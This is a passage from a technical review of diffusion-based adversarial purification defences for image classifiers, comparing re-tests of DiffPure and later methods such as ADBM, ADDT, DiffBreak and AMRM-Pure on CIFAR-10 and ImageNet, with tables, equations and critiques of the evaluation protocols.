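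The rows don't all describe the same classifier. The BPDA figure matches Nie and colleagues' result for a WideResNet-28-10, while 71.29% is their result for the larger WideResNet-70-16. Lee and Kim report 46.84% for the smaller network in their main comparison, so the 51.13% probably comes from a different setting. Nie and colleagues, Lee and Kim, and the ADBM team each used 512 images, so their figures have a margin of error of about four points either way. The fall from 71% to around 50% is far too large to be chance, but the order of the last three rows is less certain.

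### Computing gradients through the purifier

DiffPure runs its network 100 times in a row to clean one CIFAR-10 image. Ordinary backpropagation through all 100 passes needs more memory than a graphics processor has, so the early tests used approximate gradients.

BPDA with the identity gives the attacker a poor direction, because a denoiser estimates each pixel partly from its neighbours.

The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, gives exact gradients in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how closely a numerical solver retraces the purification process. Lee and Kim ran the same PGD attack with EOT on DiffPure twice, changing only how they computed the gradient. DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with their own approximation.

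Their approximation works because a diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker computes gradients through a shortened purifier, for example one with ten steps instead of 100, and then tests the resulting image on the full purifier. The gradient is exact for the shortened purifier and close to correct for the full one. The shortened purifier also draws random noise fewer times, so the gradient varies less.

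Lee and Kim compared BPDA and attacks that use gradients through the purifier on four defences. These included ADP, a noise-based purifier by Yoon and colleagues; GDMP, a diffusion purifier that uses the input image to guide the denoising; and DISCO, a purifier without a diffusion model.

| Purifier | BPDA | Gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
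| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

BPDA also ranked the defences wrongly. It made GDMP look more robust than ADP, but GDMP was less robust under the better attack. The figure for ADP is almost the same as the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues found with exact gradients.

Gradient checkpointing lets the attacker compute the gradient without approximating it. The attacker stores only the intermediate images, then works backwards and recomputes one network pass at a time. This takes roughly one additional run of the purifier, but the memory needed hardly grows with the number of steps. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) used a version of this idea to handle 1,000 diffusion steps on hardware where an earlier method could not handle 30.

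DiffAttack also has a second objective besides making the classifier wrong, which is to push the partly denoised images away from the corresponding noisy images in the forward process. Kang and colleagues reasoned that the classifier's gradient alone could vanish or explode travelling back through thousands of layers, whereas this objective acts directly on the intermediate steps. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.88% with the smaller WideResNet and 45.31% with the larger one. On ImageNet at 4/255, it fell from 40.93% to 28.13% with a ResNet-50.

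The additional objective probably contributed little. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) later ran a standard attack with exact gradients but without such an objective, and measured DiffPure's robustness at 48.05% with the smaller WideResNet. That is 1.2 points from DiffAttack's result, even though the attack used only ten steps.

### Random samples and attack steps

Even an exact gradient is correct for only one draw of the noise, so the measured robustness also depends on how many draws EOT averages over. The ADBM paper attributes the gap between its result and that of Chen and colleagues to too few attack steps or too few samples per step.

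They checked whether their own attack had the same problem. Doubling the samples from 20 to 40 gave 45.64%, and doubling the steps from 200 to 400 gave 46.16%, so neither change made a measurable difference. More computation alone seems unlikely to lower the figure much further, though a different kind of attack still could. With 100 denoising passes, 20 samples and 200 steps, the test already runs the diffusion network 400,000 times for each image.

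The choice of attack also affected measured robustness. Using gradients from the shortened purifier, Lee and Kim found that DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT. They recommend PGD with EOT for diffusion purifiers. Kang and colleagues point out that a random defence may misclassify an image by chance, so an attack that stops improving the image after its first success can stop too early. This may explain part of the difference. But AutoAttack isn't always this weak. Kassis and colleagues used it with 128 random samples per step to get their 48.05% result.

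AToP's main results also come from running AutoAttack on a randomised purifier. Its GAN runs once per image instead of 100 times, so it avoids the memory problem, and DiffPure's 25-point fall can't simply be subtracted from AToP's score. But AToP's 2.2-point lead over DiffPure was measured against a DiffPure figure that was about 24 points too high.

### Noise that confused the attack

The re-tests also help explain why DiffPure seemed much less robust with a deterministic reverse process in Nie and colleagues' original tests. Under the stronger attack in *ADBM*, the random version kept 45.83% accuracy and a deterministic version kept 41.21%, so the gap shrank from about 31 points to less than five. The two studies used different deterministic versions, but most of the apparent benefit of the added randomness seems to have come from making the attacker's gradients less useful.

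The noise added at the start does provide some protection. With a deterministic reverse process of five steps, raising the forward noise from 100 to 150 steps increased robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%.

### Comparison with adversarial training after the re-tests

DiffPure's original paper reported that the method had higher robust accuracy than adversarial training. The ADBM paper repeated the comparison with a WideResNet-70-16 and its own stronger attack. It used AutoAttack on the adversarially trained network, which has no randomness. Wang, Pang and colleagues had trained that network against $\ell_\infty$ changes using generated images. The $\ell_1$ limit restricts the total size of the changes to pixel values.

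| Defence | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 1 | $\ell_1$, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ | 93.25% | 70.72% | 28.98% | 8.48% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 60.8% | 44.3% |

Adversarial training now leads by 28 points on the attack used in its training. DiffPure still leads by 32 points on $\ell_2$ changes and 36 on $\ell_1$ changes. These tests therefore support the main argument for purification, that it protects against attacks not used in training, more than the claim that it beats adversarial training at 8/255.

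DiffPure also does well against attackers who can't compute gradients through it. On photographs of house numbers, with perturbations limited to 8/255, its accuracy was 93.93% on clean images and at least 92.15% under three attacks that use only the model's outputs. Its accuracy was 91.49% on adversarial examples computed on the classifier without the purifier. All of these attacks are much weaker than a white-box attack.

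### One purification or several

All the DiffPure results so far come from a single-purification test, which means purifying each attacked image once and recording whether the classifier is right. Because the purifier is random, the classifier could give a different answer if the same image were purified again.

In *DiffHammer*, Wang and colleagues object that this underestimates the risk from an attacker who can submit an image repeatedly. Suppose the classifier gets an attacked image wrong with probability $p$ on each run. If the runs are independent, the chance that it is right in all $M$ of them is

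$$(1-p)^M$$

With a 95% chance of a correct answer per run, ten runs leave

$$0.95^{10} = 0.599$$

or about 60%. The attacker therefore has a 40% chance of at least one success, without improving the image between attempts.

A 95% score in the single-purification test doesn't determine a test set's score over ten runs. The score stays at 95% if the same 5% of images always fail and the rest never do, but drops to 60% if every image fails 5% of the time. The single-purification test can't distinguish these cases, and Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of the risk over $M$ attempts needs at least $M$ runs per image. This is because the average of any score based on $N$ right-or-wrong outcomes is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $N$, while the probability of surviving ten runs, $(1-p)^{10}$, has degree ten.

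DiffPure is closer to the second case than a defender would like. When Wang and colleagues ran ten purifications of each attacked image, 46.3% of the images were classified correctly in some runs and wrongly in others. They put the attack's success at 41.7% when judged by one run and 59.6% when judged by ten. (The paper labels these two figures as robustness, but the comparison only makes sense if they are success rates.)

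They therefore propose a worst-of-N test, which counts an attack as successful if any of $N$ purifications leads to an error, usually with $N=10$.

### When a worst-of-N test is appropriate

A worst-of-ten test suits a system in which the attacker needs only one error and has about ten attempts. Wang and colleagues give the example of a login, where one wrong acceptance lets the attacker in and a limit on attempts can block further tries. Kassis and colleagues note that an attacker can keep trying against a spam or phishing filter that doesn't remember earlier submissions. Ten runs are too few to test such a filter. With Gaussian noise, almost any output is possible in principle, so a random defence's worst-of-$N$ accuracy tends towards zero as the number of runs $N$ grows.

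The test is too harsh for a system that classifies each input once and keeps the answer, or one where a failed attempt exposes the attacker. The relevant measure for these systems is the average chance of an error, which a tester can estimate by purifying each image many times. This average is the chance that an attacker with one attempt succeeds. Kassis and colleagues call it unreliable because a few fragile images could dominate it, but every image has the same weight.

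The worst-of-ten test also lowers accuracy on clean images. Wang and colleagues found that DiffPure classified unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly in 90.98% of runs, but got only 76.56% of the images right in all ten. If every image had the same error rate, only 39% would have been classified correctly every time, so the errors are concentrated in certain images. A worst-of-ten result under attack should be compared with the 76.56%, not with the usual clean accuracy of about 90%.

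The way the test chooses the attacked image can also inflate the measured error rate. Wang and colleagues check for errors throughout the attack, as do Kassis and colleagues, who stop at the first success. With ten purifications at each of 100 steps, an image can have up to 1,000 chances to fail. If each run had a 0.5% chance of error, ten runs would all be correct 95% of the time, but 1,000 would all be correct less than 1% of the time. An attacker can look for a promising image on their own copy of the system, but the target will then purify it with new noise. To measure the risk from ten submissions, the tester should choose the image first and then purify it ten more times.

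Another experiment by Kassis and colleagues comes closer to this. They purified only the final attacked image, 20 times, and counted any error as a success for the attack. DiffPure kept 30.86% accuracy, well above their main worst-of-ten result, even though the main test allowed half as many purifications of each image. The classifiers and the number of attack steps also differed, so the effect of the stopping rule is uncertain.

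### What DiffHammer and DiffBreak found

Wang and colleagues also designed a new attack, DiffHammer. Averaging gradients works when one change to the image can mislead most purification runs. If half the runs fail when a pixel is brighter and the other half when it is darker, the two gradients cancel, and the average doesn't show the attacker which way to change the pixel. DiffHammer instead looks for the largest group of runs that share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight. Wang and colleagues report robust accuracies below 30% for the purifiers they tested with ten purifications per image.

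Kassis and colleagues argue that errors in the gradient code had made several attacks, including DiffHammer, weaker than they should have been. They list these faults:

- **Too few random samples.** In a test on one image, the variation between repeated gradient estimates kept falling until about 64 samples, whereas earlier work typically used 10 to 20.
- **Mismatched times.** Rounding can make the recomputed network passes use slightly different time values from the original ones, and the error grows over a long purification.
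- **Different noise on the way back.** Checkpointing has to reuse the noise from the original run. For DiffPure this hardly matters, because the noise is simply added and drops out of the gradient, but it can matter for purifiers that use guidance.
- **Missing guidance gradients.** GDMP compares the picture with the original input at every step, so the input affects the result through a second route, which earlier attacks ignored.
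- **Mixed step sizes.** The DiffHammer code ran the purifier forwards with small steps but computed gradients for larger ones, so the gradients didn't match the images.

For the fault of mismatched times, they found a relative error of 100% at DiffPure's usual setting and concluded that the faulty gradient was almost at right angles to the correct one. But a gradient with the right direction and almost no length would give the same error. In the single-purification test, DiffAttack's original code also produced nearly the same accuracy as their corrected attack, so the faults can't have substantially weakened every earlier attack. The ADBM team also gained nothing by increasing the number of samples from 20 to 40.

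Including guidance gradients in the attack had a much clearer effect. MimicDiffusion is a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its original evaluation gave 92.67% robust accuracy with a WideResNet-28-10. When Kassis and colleagues included the guidance gradients and classified each image by a vote over 128 purifications, robust accuracy was 25.78%. The original attack had lacked a usable gradient, as had the original attacks on several defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018.

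The next table gives their results for DiffPure with a WideResNet-70-16 at 8/255. The first column of results comes from the original attack code, as Wang and colleagues ran it, and the other columns come from attacks with the corrected gradients.

| Attack | Worst of ten, original code | Worst of ten, corrected | Majority of ten, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard, full gradients | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
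| DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |

The original code used PGD as its standard attack and the corrected version used AutoAttack, so not all of the fall from 36.91% to 17.19% comes from better gradients. The 17.19% figure was measured on 256 test images, which gives it a margin of error of about 4.6 points either way. TARO is a later reply to this result.

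Most of the difference between 46% and 17% comes from how the test counts success. When Kassis and colleagues used their corrected gradients with a single purification per image, they measured 48.05% robust accuracy, no lower than the figures from Lee and Kim, Kang and colleagues or the ADBM team. The effect is even clearer with BPDA, a weak attack on DiffPure. A majority vote still classified 72.27% of the images correctly, but only 32.81% passed the worst-of-ten test.

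DiffPure still compares very poorly with adversarial training when an attacker can resubmit images. An ordinary adversarially trained classifier is deterministic, so its worst-of-ten accuracy equals its single-run accuracy.

Kassis and colleagues conclude that DiffHammer's special treatment of vulnerable runs is unnecessary. They compare the attacks mainly by majority vote, where DiffHammer beat the standard attack by only about one point on DiffPure and did worse than it on GDMP. But DiffHammer targets a group of runs that fail together, which need not be a majority. In the worst-of-ten test, which it was built for, it reduced DiffPure's robustness to 10.16%, compared with 17.19% for the standard attack.

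### Majority voting

Kassis and colleagues propose that the defender should also purify each image several times and return the most common label. An attacker then has to mislead most of the runs instead of one. Voting raises accuracy if each run is usually right, but lowers it if each run is usually wrong. With 11 independent runs, voting raises a single-run accuracy of 70% to about 92%, but lowers one of 30% to about 8%.

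Voting therefore removes much of the risk from resubmission, but it doesn't help when most runs misclassify an image. In the corrected tests on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy with voting was 39.45%, more than double its worst-of-ten accuracy but no higher than the single-purification results. GDMP's worst-of-ten accuracy was 7.03%, and its accuracy with voting was 16.8%. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure with a WideResNet-50-2 had 12.11% accuracy in a worst-of-eight test and 29.69% with a vote over eight runs.

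Purifying each input ten times also takes ten times as much computation, and the defence was already slow. A vote over ten runs has no robustness guarantee, unlike the much larger votes in randomized smoothing.

### What DiffBreak's theorem proves

Kassis and colleagues claim that an attack with correct gradients targets the diffusion model rather than the classifier, and steers it into generating adversarial images. They say this disproves an earlier argument for diffusion purification. Its supporters had argued that the reverse process moves any input back towards natural images, so an attacker can at best try to find a perturbation that survives it.

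Their proof starts from the probability that the classifier gives a wrong label to the purified image. In simplified notation, let $u$ be a purified image, $p(u\,|\,x)$ the probability density of obtaining it from input $x$, and $W(u)$ the probability that the classifier gets it wrong. Then

$$Q(x) = \int W(u)\,p(u\,|\,x)\,du, \qquad \nabla Q(x) = \int W(u)\,\nabla_x\, p(u\,|\,x)\,du$$

The classifier's response $W(u)$ to a given purified image doesn't depend on $x$. Changing the input only changes which purified images are likely, and in this sense the attack acts on the purifier. If $\omega$ stands for all the random noise in one run and $g(x,\omega)$ for the resulting image, the same gradient is

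$$\nabla Q(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[\nabla_x W(g(x,\omega))\big]$$

which is what EOT estimates by averaging over runs.

A crude example shows both views. Suppose a purifier adds uniform random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to a single number, and the classifier is wrong whenever the result exceeds 0.5. An input of 0.45 produces an error in 25% of runs, and an attacker who raises it to 0.48 increases this to 40%. We can describe the attack as changing the distribution of the purifier's outputs or as moving each output towards the classifier's error region. Both descriptions are correct, so the mathematics doesn't show that the attack targets the purifier rather than the classifier.

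This purifier also has no trained network, so the result can't depend on a flaw in one. The theorem holds for any random purifier that is smooth enough, even one that models natural images perfectly. In the proof's notation, the diffusion model's parameters depend on the input, but the trained weights stay fixed during an attack and only the values the network computes from them change.

The theorem shows that averaged gradients, given enough samples, point in the direction that most increases the chance of an error, but not that a change within 8/255 can increase that chance by much. If a purifier added so much noise that the input hardly affected its output, the theorem would still hold, but the gradient would be almost zero and the attack would fail. The evidence for DiffPure's weakness therefore comes from the tests, which measure how far robustness falls.

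The theorem also doesn't prove that the purified images look unnatural. They may not need to look unnatural to fool a classifier, since Athalye and colleagues had found with Defense-GAN that realistic images can do so.

### Smooth changes and a perceptual limit

Majority voting left DiffPure with some robustness at 8/255, so Kassis and colleagues tried a different kind of change to the image. Most attacks alter neighbouring pixels independently, which produces a fine, grainy pattern. Their attack, adapted from a method for removing watermarks, alters whole neighbourhoods of pixels together. Such smooth changes are called low-frequency because they vary slowly across the image.

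Under this attack, DiffPure with majority voting had 2.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 and 3.13% with a WideResNet-70-16. The CIFAR-10 vote used 128 purifications, so these low figures don't come from a single unlucky run. On ImageNet, accuracy was 0% with all three classifiers.

Smooth changes probably survive because a denoiser treats them as part of the picture. DiffPure's usual noise has a standard deviation of about 43 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale. Averaging over a block of 8 by 8 pixels reduces this to about 5, so a shift of 8 across the whole block remains visible. A grainy pattern of the same size is just as detectable to someone who knows the exact pattern, but a diffusion model has learned that natural pictures contain smooth areas, so it is more likely to remove the grain.

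The near-zero figures aren't comparable with the results at 8/255 because this attack doesn't limit the change to each pixel value. It limits LPIPS, a measure of visual difference computed from a neural network's activations, to 0.05, so some pixels can change by far more than 8/255. The fall from 39.45% to about 3% therefore reflects both a different pattern of changes and a different limit on them, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

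Kassis and colleagues say that the limit guarantees changes too faint to notice, and cite earlier work on image hashing and watermarks that used the same threshold. But LPIPS only estimates what people perceive, and a threshold that works for one kind of image or alteration may not suit another. Asking people to compare the CIFAR-10 originals with the attacked versions would give better evidence. The attack also works against adversarially trained classifiers. It reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, apparently with DiffPure in front, to 0.78%.

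## 2024-2026: later ways of training purifiers and classifiers together

After the re-tests lowered the estimate of DiffPure's robust accuracy to about 46%, several groups tried to raise it through training. Lin and colleagues had found it too slow to train a diffusion model through its whole reverse process. Two teams avoided this by training on single denoising steps. Others trained the classifier itself, a masked autoencoder, or a network that guides the diffusion model. Their published robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 range from 17% to 89%, but they tested against such different attacks that these scores can't be used to rank the defences.

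### ADBM: a diffusion model trained on attacked images

DiffPure's diffusion model was trained to denoise noisy versions of clean images, but as a defence it receives noisy versions of attacked ones. At DiffPure's usual setting, these two kinds of noisy image still differ. *ADBM* (adversarial diffusion bridge model) fine-tunes the diffusion model to turn a noisy attacked image into the clean original.

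Let $x$ be a clean image, $\epsilon$ Gaussian noise, and $\alpha_t$ the share of the image's variance that remains after $t$ noising steps. Ordinary diffusion training, in which a network $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts the noise in a noisy image, minimises

$$L_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\; t\big)\Big\|^2$$

ADBM adds the attacker's change $\delta$ to both the input and the target:

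$$L_{\text{ADBM}} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\epsilon + \frac{c_t}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\,\delta - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon + c_t\,\delta,\; t\big)\Big\|^2$$

$$c_t = \frac{\alpha_T\,(1-\alpha_t)}{(1-\alpha_T)\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Here $T$ is the step at which purification starts. The target now contains everything that separates the noisy image from the clean one, so a network that predicted it perfectly would recover $x$ exactly.

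The coefficient $c_t$ gradually reduces the attack, so the input contains the whole change $\delta$ at step $T$ and none of it at step 0. On DiffPure's CIFAR-10 schedule with $T=100$, about a quarter of the change is left at step 50. Li and colleagues derived this $c_t$ so that the reverse steps don't depend on $\delta$, which the defender can't separate from the attacked image.

The attack is still a small part of what the network has to predict. At step 100, an 8/255 change makes up about 3% of the target's average squared size, and the noise makes up the rest.

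Li and colleagues also prove a bound for a purifier with a single reverse step. The expected squared distance between the purified and clean images is at most

$$\frac{(1-\alpha_T)\,T}{\alpha_T}\,L_{\text{ADBM}}$$

For $T=100$, the factor in front of the loss is about 11.6. Purification would be perfect if the loss were zero, but no denoiser can reach zero because the same noisy image could have come from many clean ones. If the network left 1% of the noise's variance unexplained, the bound would allow a typical error of 43 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale, which is as large as the noise, so the evidence for ADBM has to come from its tests.

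### How ADBM makes its training attacks

For each training image, Li and colleagues draw one time $t$ and one sample of noise. The diffusion model estimates the clean image in a single pass, and a frozen classifier labels the estimate. The researchers then use three PGD steps of size 8/255 to search for the perturbation $\delta$, limited to 8/255, that most increases the classification loss.

The classifier has no other role in training. The diffusion model's training loss, $L_{\text{ADBM}}$, contains no classification loss, whereas AToP uses the classifier's loss both to create the attack and to update the purifier.

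The time and the noise stay fixed during the attack and the update that follows. This makes the attacked function deterministic, so the attack doesn't need to average over random draws, which saves a great deal of computation. With all its design choices in place, ADBM had an average robust accuracy of 53.5% over three kinds of attack. The average fell to about 50% when the team stopped fixing the time, stopped fixing the noise, or created $\delta$ without the classifier. DiffPure's average was 49.1%, so weaker training attacks removed most of ADBM's gain over it.

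Fine-tuning took 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training. But a single denoising pass only approximates the full reverse process, so the training examples may still not be the worst-case inputs for the finished system.

### ADBM's results on seen and unseen attacks

Li and colleagues tested ADBM with the exact-gradient PGD attack they had used to re-test DiffPure. Both purifiers used five deterministic reverse steps. The table also includes adversarially trained classifiers, tested with AutoAttack. All the trained defences were trained with $\ell_\infty$ changes, so the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks were unseen. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-100 is a hundred-class subset of ImageNet.

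| Dataset | Defence | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 53.5% |
| SVHN | Adversarial training | 95.56% | 64.00% | 0.14% | 5.07% | 23.1% |
| SVHN | DiffPure | 93.9% | 39.7% | 46.1% | 63.3% | 49.7% |
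| SVHN | ADBM | 93.5% | 47.9% | 51.2% | 65.7% | 54.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | Adversarial training | 79.5% | 50.3% | 3.9% | 23.8% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | DiffPure | 77.3% | 22.2% | 55.5% | 58.4% | 45.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | ADBM | 79.5% | 25.2% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 48.4% |

The limits were 8/255, 12 and 1 for the two small-image datasets, and 4/255, 75 and 2 for ImageNet-100.

On CIFAR-10, ADBM beat DiffPure by an average of 4.4 points. The team ran each attack three times on 512 images. If each run used different images, the margin of error for a difference would be about 3.4 points. The gains on $\ell_\infty$ (5.5 points) and $\ell_1$ (5.3) are larger than that, but the gain on $\ell_2$ (2.5) is smaller. However, ADBM beat DiffPure under every attack on all three datasets, and by an average of 3.8 points on a fourth, Tiny-ImageNet, so the improvement is most likely real but modest.

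Training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks didn't make the purifier worse against the other two kinds, which is a risk for any adversarially trained purifier. ADBM also did slightly better than DiffPure on ImageNet-100 against four attacks that either don't use a pixel-wise limit in the usual way or generate their changes with a diffusion model. For example, on Natural Color Fool, which alters colours, ADBM scored 33.9% and DiffPure 30.1%. But these were black-box attacks, which test the purifier less severely.

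On white-box versions of the attack used in training, ADBM is 23 points behind adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and has half its robust accuracy on ImageNet-100. These results don't support the paper's description of ADBM as competitive with adversarial training on that attack. ADBM's average is higher only because of the unseen attacks, which make up two of the three columns.

ADBM purifiers also worked with classifiers they weren't trained for. A purifier trained with attacks on a WideResNet-70-16 averaged 52.9% in front of a WideResNet-28-10, compared with 53.1% for one trained for that network. In front of a vision transformer it reached 43.2%, compared with 45.1% for a purifier trained for the transformer and 39.5% for DiffPure. Liao and colleagues had seen similar transfer with their denoiser, but only under attacks that ignored the denoiser, whereas the attacks on ADBM went through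 the whole system.

With a single reverse step, the fine-tuned model still averaged 52.8% and took 0.06 seconds to purify and classify a CIFAR-10 image on an NVIDIA 3090, compared with 4.4 seconds for DiffPure with 100 steps.

### ADDT, and an attacker who knows the noise

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked how much of a diffusion purifier's robustness comes from removing the attack and how much from randomness. In an ordinary white-box test, the attacker knows every weight but not the noise the defence will draw. The researchers also gave the attacker the noise, which makes the purifier a fixed function and lets the attacker search for a change to the input that defeats the purifier for those particular draws.

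*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) reprints the CIFAR-10 results. The last two columns give accuracy at 8/255 against an attacker who knows the noise, before and after the training method described below.

| Reverse process | Clean, before training | Clean, after | Known noise, before | Known noise, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 85.94% | 85.64% | 16.80% | 17.09% |
| deterministic | 88.38% | 88.77% | 4.98% | 39.16% |

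The deterministic version still adds random noise at the start. In ADBM's tests of similar purifiers, which did not reveal the noise to the attacker, the random version kept 45.83% and the deterministic one 41.21%. The implementations differ, so the comparison is rough, but that difference would not explain falls of about 30 points. An untrained purifier seems to remove little of an attack aimed at its particular noise, so much of its robustness comes from the attacker not knowing that noise.

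The protection is still real, because a defender can draw the noise after the image arrives, so a real attacker wouldn't know it. Randomized smoothing's guarantee also assumes that the attacker chooses the image before the defence draws its noise. But this protection depends on chance in each run, so it weakens when an attacker can submit the same image many times. The experiment also undermines Nie and colleagues' explanation that the noise washes out the attack.

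The team's remedy, adversarial denoising diffusion training (ADDT), trains the diffusion model itself to remove attacks. Much as in ADBM, a frozen classifier guides the search for a harmful change, using the diffusion model's estimate of the clean image. ADBM inserts this change directly, with a coefficient that fades over time, whereas ADDT first makes it look like Gaussian noise, the kind of input diffusion models are trained on.

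ADDT turns the attacker's changes into Gaussian noise by matching their ranks to those of random draws. Suppose the changes to three pixel values are 0.03, −0.02 and 0.01, and three random Gaussian draws are −0.8, 0.1 and 1.2. ADDT assigns the largest draw to the pixel with the largest change, and so on, giving 1.2, −0.8 and 0.1. The result keeps the order of the attacker's changes but has the distribution of Gaussian noise. ADDT mixes it with fresh noise and trains the model to recover the clean image.

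Training raised the deterministic version's accuracy under known noise from 4.98% to 39.16%. Randomness can't explain this gain, so it is strong evidence that the purifier learned to remove part of the attack. The version with random reverse steps gained only 0.3 points, so the training doesn't work equally well with every reverse process.

### Guiding a diffusion model without retraining it

In a 2024 paper that followed AToP, Lin, Tao and colleagues trained a separate network to guide the diffusion model's reverse process instead of fine-tuning the model itself. As in TRADES, the training compares how the network treats clean and attacked images, so the network learns to favour images that keep their class under attack.

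This makes adversarial training practical because the guide is much smaller than the diffusion model. A defender can also retrain the guide for a new attack. But the attacked image now influences the output through both the guide and the noisy image, and a convincing test needs exact gradients through both routes, as Kassis and colleagues' re-test of MimicDiffusion showed.

### AMRM-Pure: an attack run in reverse

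*AMRM-Pure* uses networks that hide some patches of an image and rebuild them from the visible ones. Such a network assigns attention weights, which determine how much each visible patch contributes to a hidden one. The paper reports that adversarial changes disturb these weights and make the reconstruction worse. The defence therefore alters the incoming image in small steps to lower the reconstruction loss:

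$$x^{s} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x^{s-1} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{\text{rec}}(x^{s-1})\big),\; \eta\Big)$$

This is a PGD attack run in reverse, with a step size $\lambda$ and a limit $\eta$ on the total change. One version uses a masked autoencoder, and the other uses MaskDiT, a diffusion model trained on masked images.

The fine-tuned version, RAMRM-Pure, creates its attacks on the whole system in advance, by solving

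$$\max_{\delta}\; L_C\big(P_\theta(x' + \delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $x'$ is a training image with added Gaussian noise, $P_\theta$ is the purifier and $L_C$ is the classifier's loss. In the second stage, the team adjusts $\theta$ to lower the classification loss on the saved examples. (The paper prints this loss without $P_\theta$, but then $\theta$ would have no effect on it.) RAMRM-Pure uses only the classification loss in this stage, whereas AToP and ADBM both keep a term that compares the output with an image.

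With MaskDiT and a WideResNet-28-10, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.03% to 93.11% and robust accuracy from 50.57% to 62.13%. The attack was PGD with 200 steps and 20 random samples. With the masked autoencoder, robust accuracy rose from 40.53% to 45.15%. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy with MaskDiT rose from 32.29% to 36.87%.

Much of the 11.6-point gain on CIFAR-10 depends on one setting. The team varied the number of diffusion time steps and measured robust accuracy each time:

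| Time steps | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 49.27% | 50.41% | 50.57% | 51.69% |
| After fine-tuning | 49.22% | 51.34% | 62.13% | 58.22% |

The main result uses 25 steps. Fine-tuning made no difference at 15 steps and added less than a point at 20. If the team chose 25 steps by looking at these test results, part of the gain comes from that choice. When they used the same two networks as ordinary diffusion purifiers, without the reversed attack, fine-tuning added 4.6 points, close to ADBM's gain.

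The sign function is a more serious problem because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The exact gradient of an unclipped purification step is therefore the identity, so differentiating exactly through the purifier would give the same gradient as BPDA with the identity. That gradient contains no information about how the purifier responds to a change in the image. The same zero derivative blocks the gradient to $\theta$ during fine-tuning. The team cites the exact-gradient method of the ADBM and ADDT papers but doesn't explain how it handled the sign function. Its BPDA test left 85.41% accuracy and its PGD attack left 62.13%, so the PGD attack must have used more than the identity gradient or run for much longer.

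An attacker could replace the sign with a smooth function on the backward pass, as Athalye and colleagues did for thermometer encoding. The team instead designed an attack that combines the reconstruction and classification losses. Even when weighted most heavily towards misclassification, this attack left accuracy at 88.27%. It is so much weaker than plain PGD that it doesn't test the defence, and the two tailored attacks on ME-Net had the same problem.

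The paper also claims that RAMRM-Pure beats adversarial training, with 75.83% robust accuracy under AutoAttack against 63.35% for a network that Wang and colleagues trained with a million extra images. But the paper notes that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion models. Under the paper's own stronger attack, RAMRM-Pure reaches 62.13%, slightly below the adversarially trained network. Some results are also inconsistent. For a WideResNet-70-16 and $\ell_2$ changes of up to 1, the paper reports 69.57%, 73.57% and 75.50% in different places. An independent test would have to establish which is right.

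### PurSAMERE: training the classifier instead

Like Yang and colleagues, Hoang and colleagues train the classifier and leave the purifier fixed. Their purifier removes nearly all randomness. It searches near the incoming image for a point where a pre-trained score model reconstructs noisy copies well, as measured by

$$R(x;\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\big\|\xi + \sigma\, s(x + \sigma\xi;\,\sigma)\big\|^2$$

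Here $\xi$ is Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ is its size and $s$ is the score. If the model removes the noise perfectly, the two terms cancel. For small $\sigma$ and an image with $d$ pixel values,

$$R(x;\sigma) \approx d + \sigma^2\|s(x)\|^2 + 2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla s(x)\big)$$

The middle term is smallest where the score is zero, which happens at peaks, troughs and saddle points of the probability density. The last term steers the search towards the peaks, because the density curves downwards there. The search therefore moves the image towards a nearby image that is typical under the model's distribution.

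A learned score has errors, which can create narrow false minima. At each of 232 noise levels, the purifier moves the image uphill by an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.5, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original position. This favours broad minima over narrow ones. The purifier estimates $R$ at each level from four noise samples, which Hoang and colleagues fix in advance so that the same image always gives the same output.

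They then train the classifier $h$ equally on clean images $x$ and their purified versions $x_{\text{pur}}$:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell\big(h(x), y\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell\big(h(x_{\text{pur}}), y\big)$$

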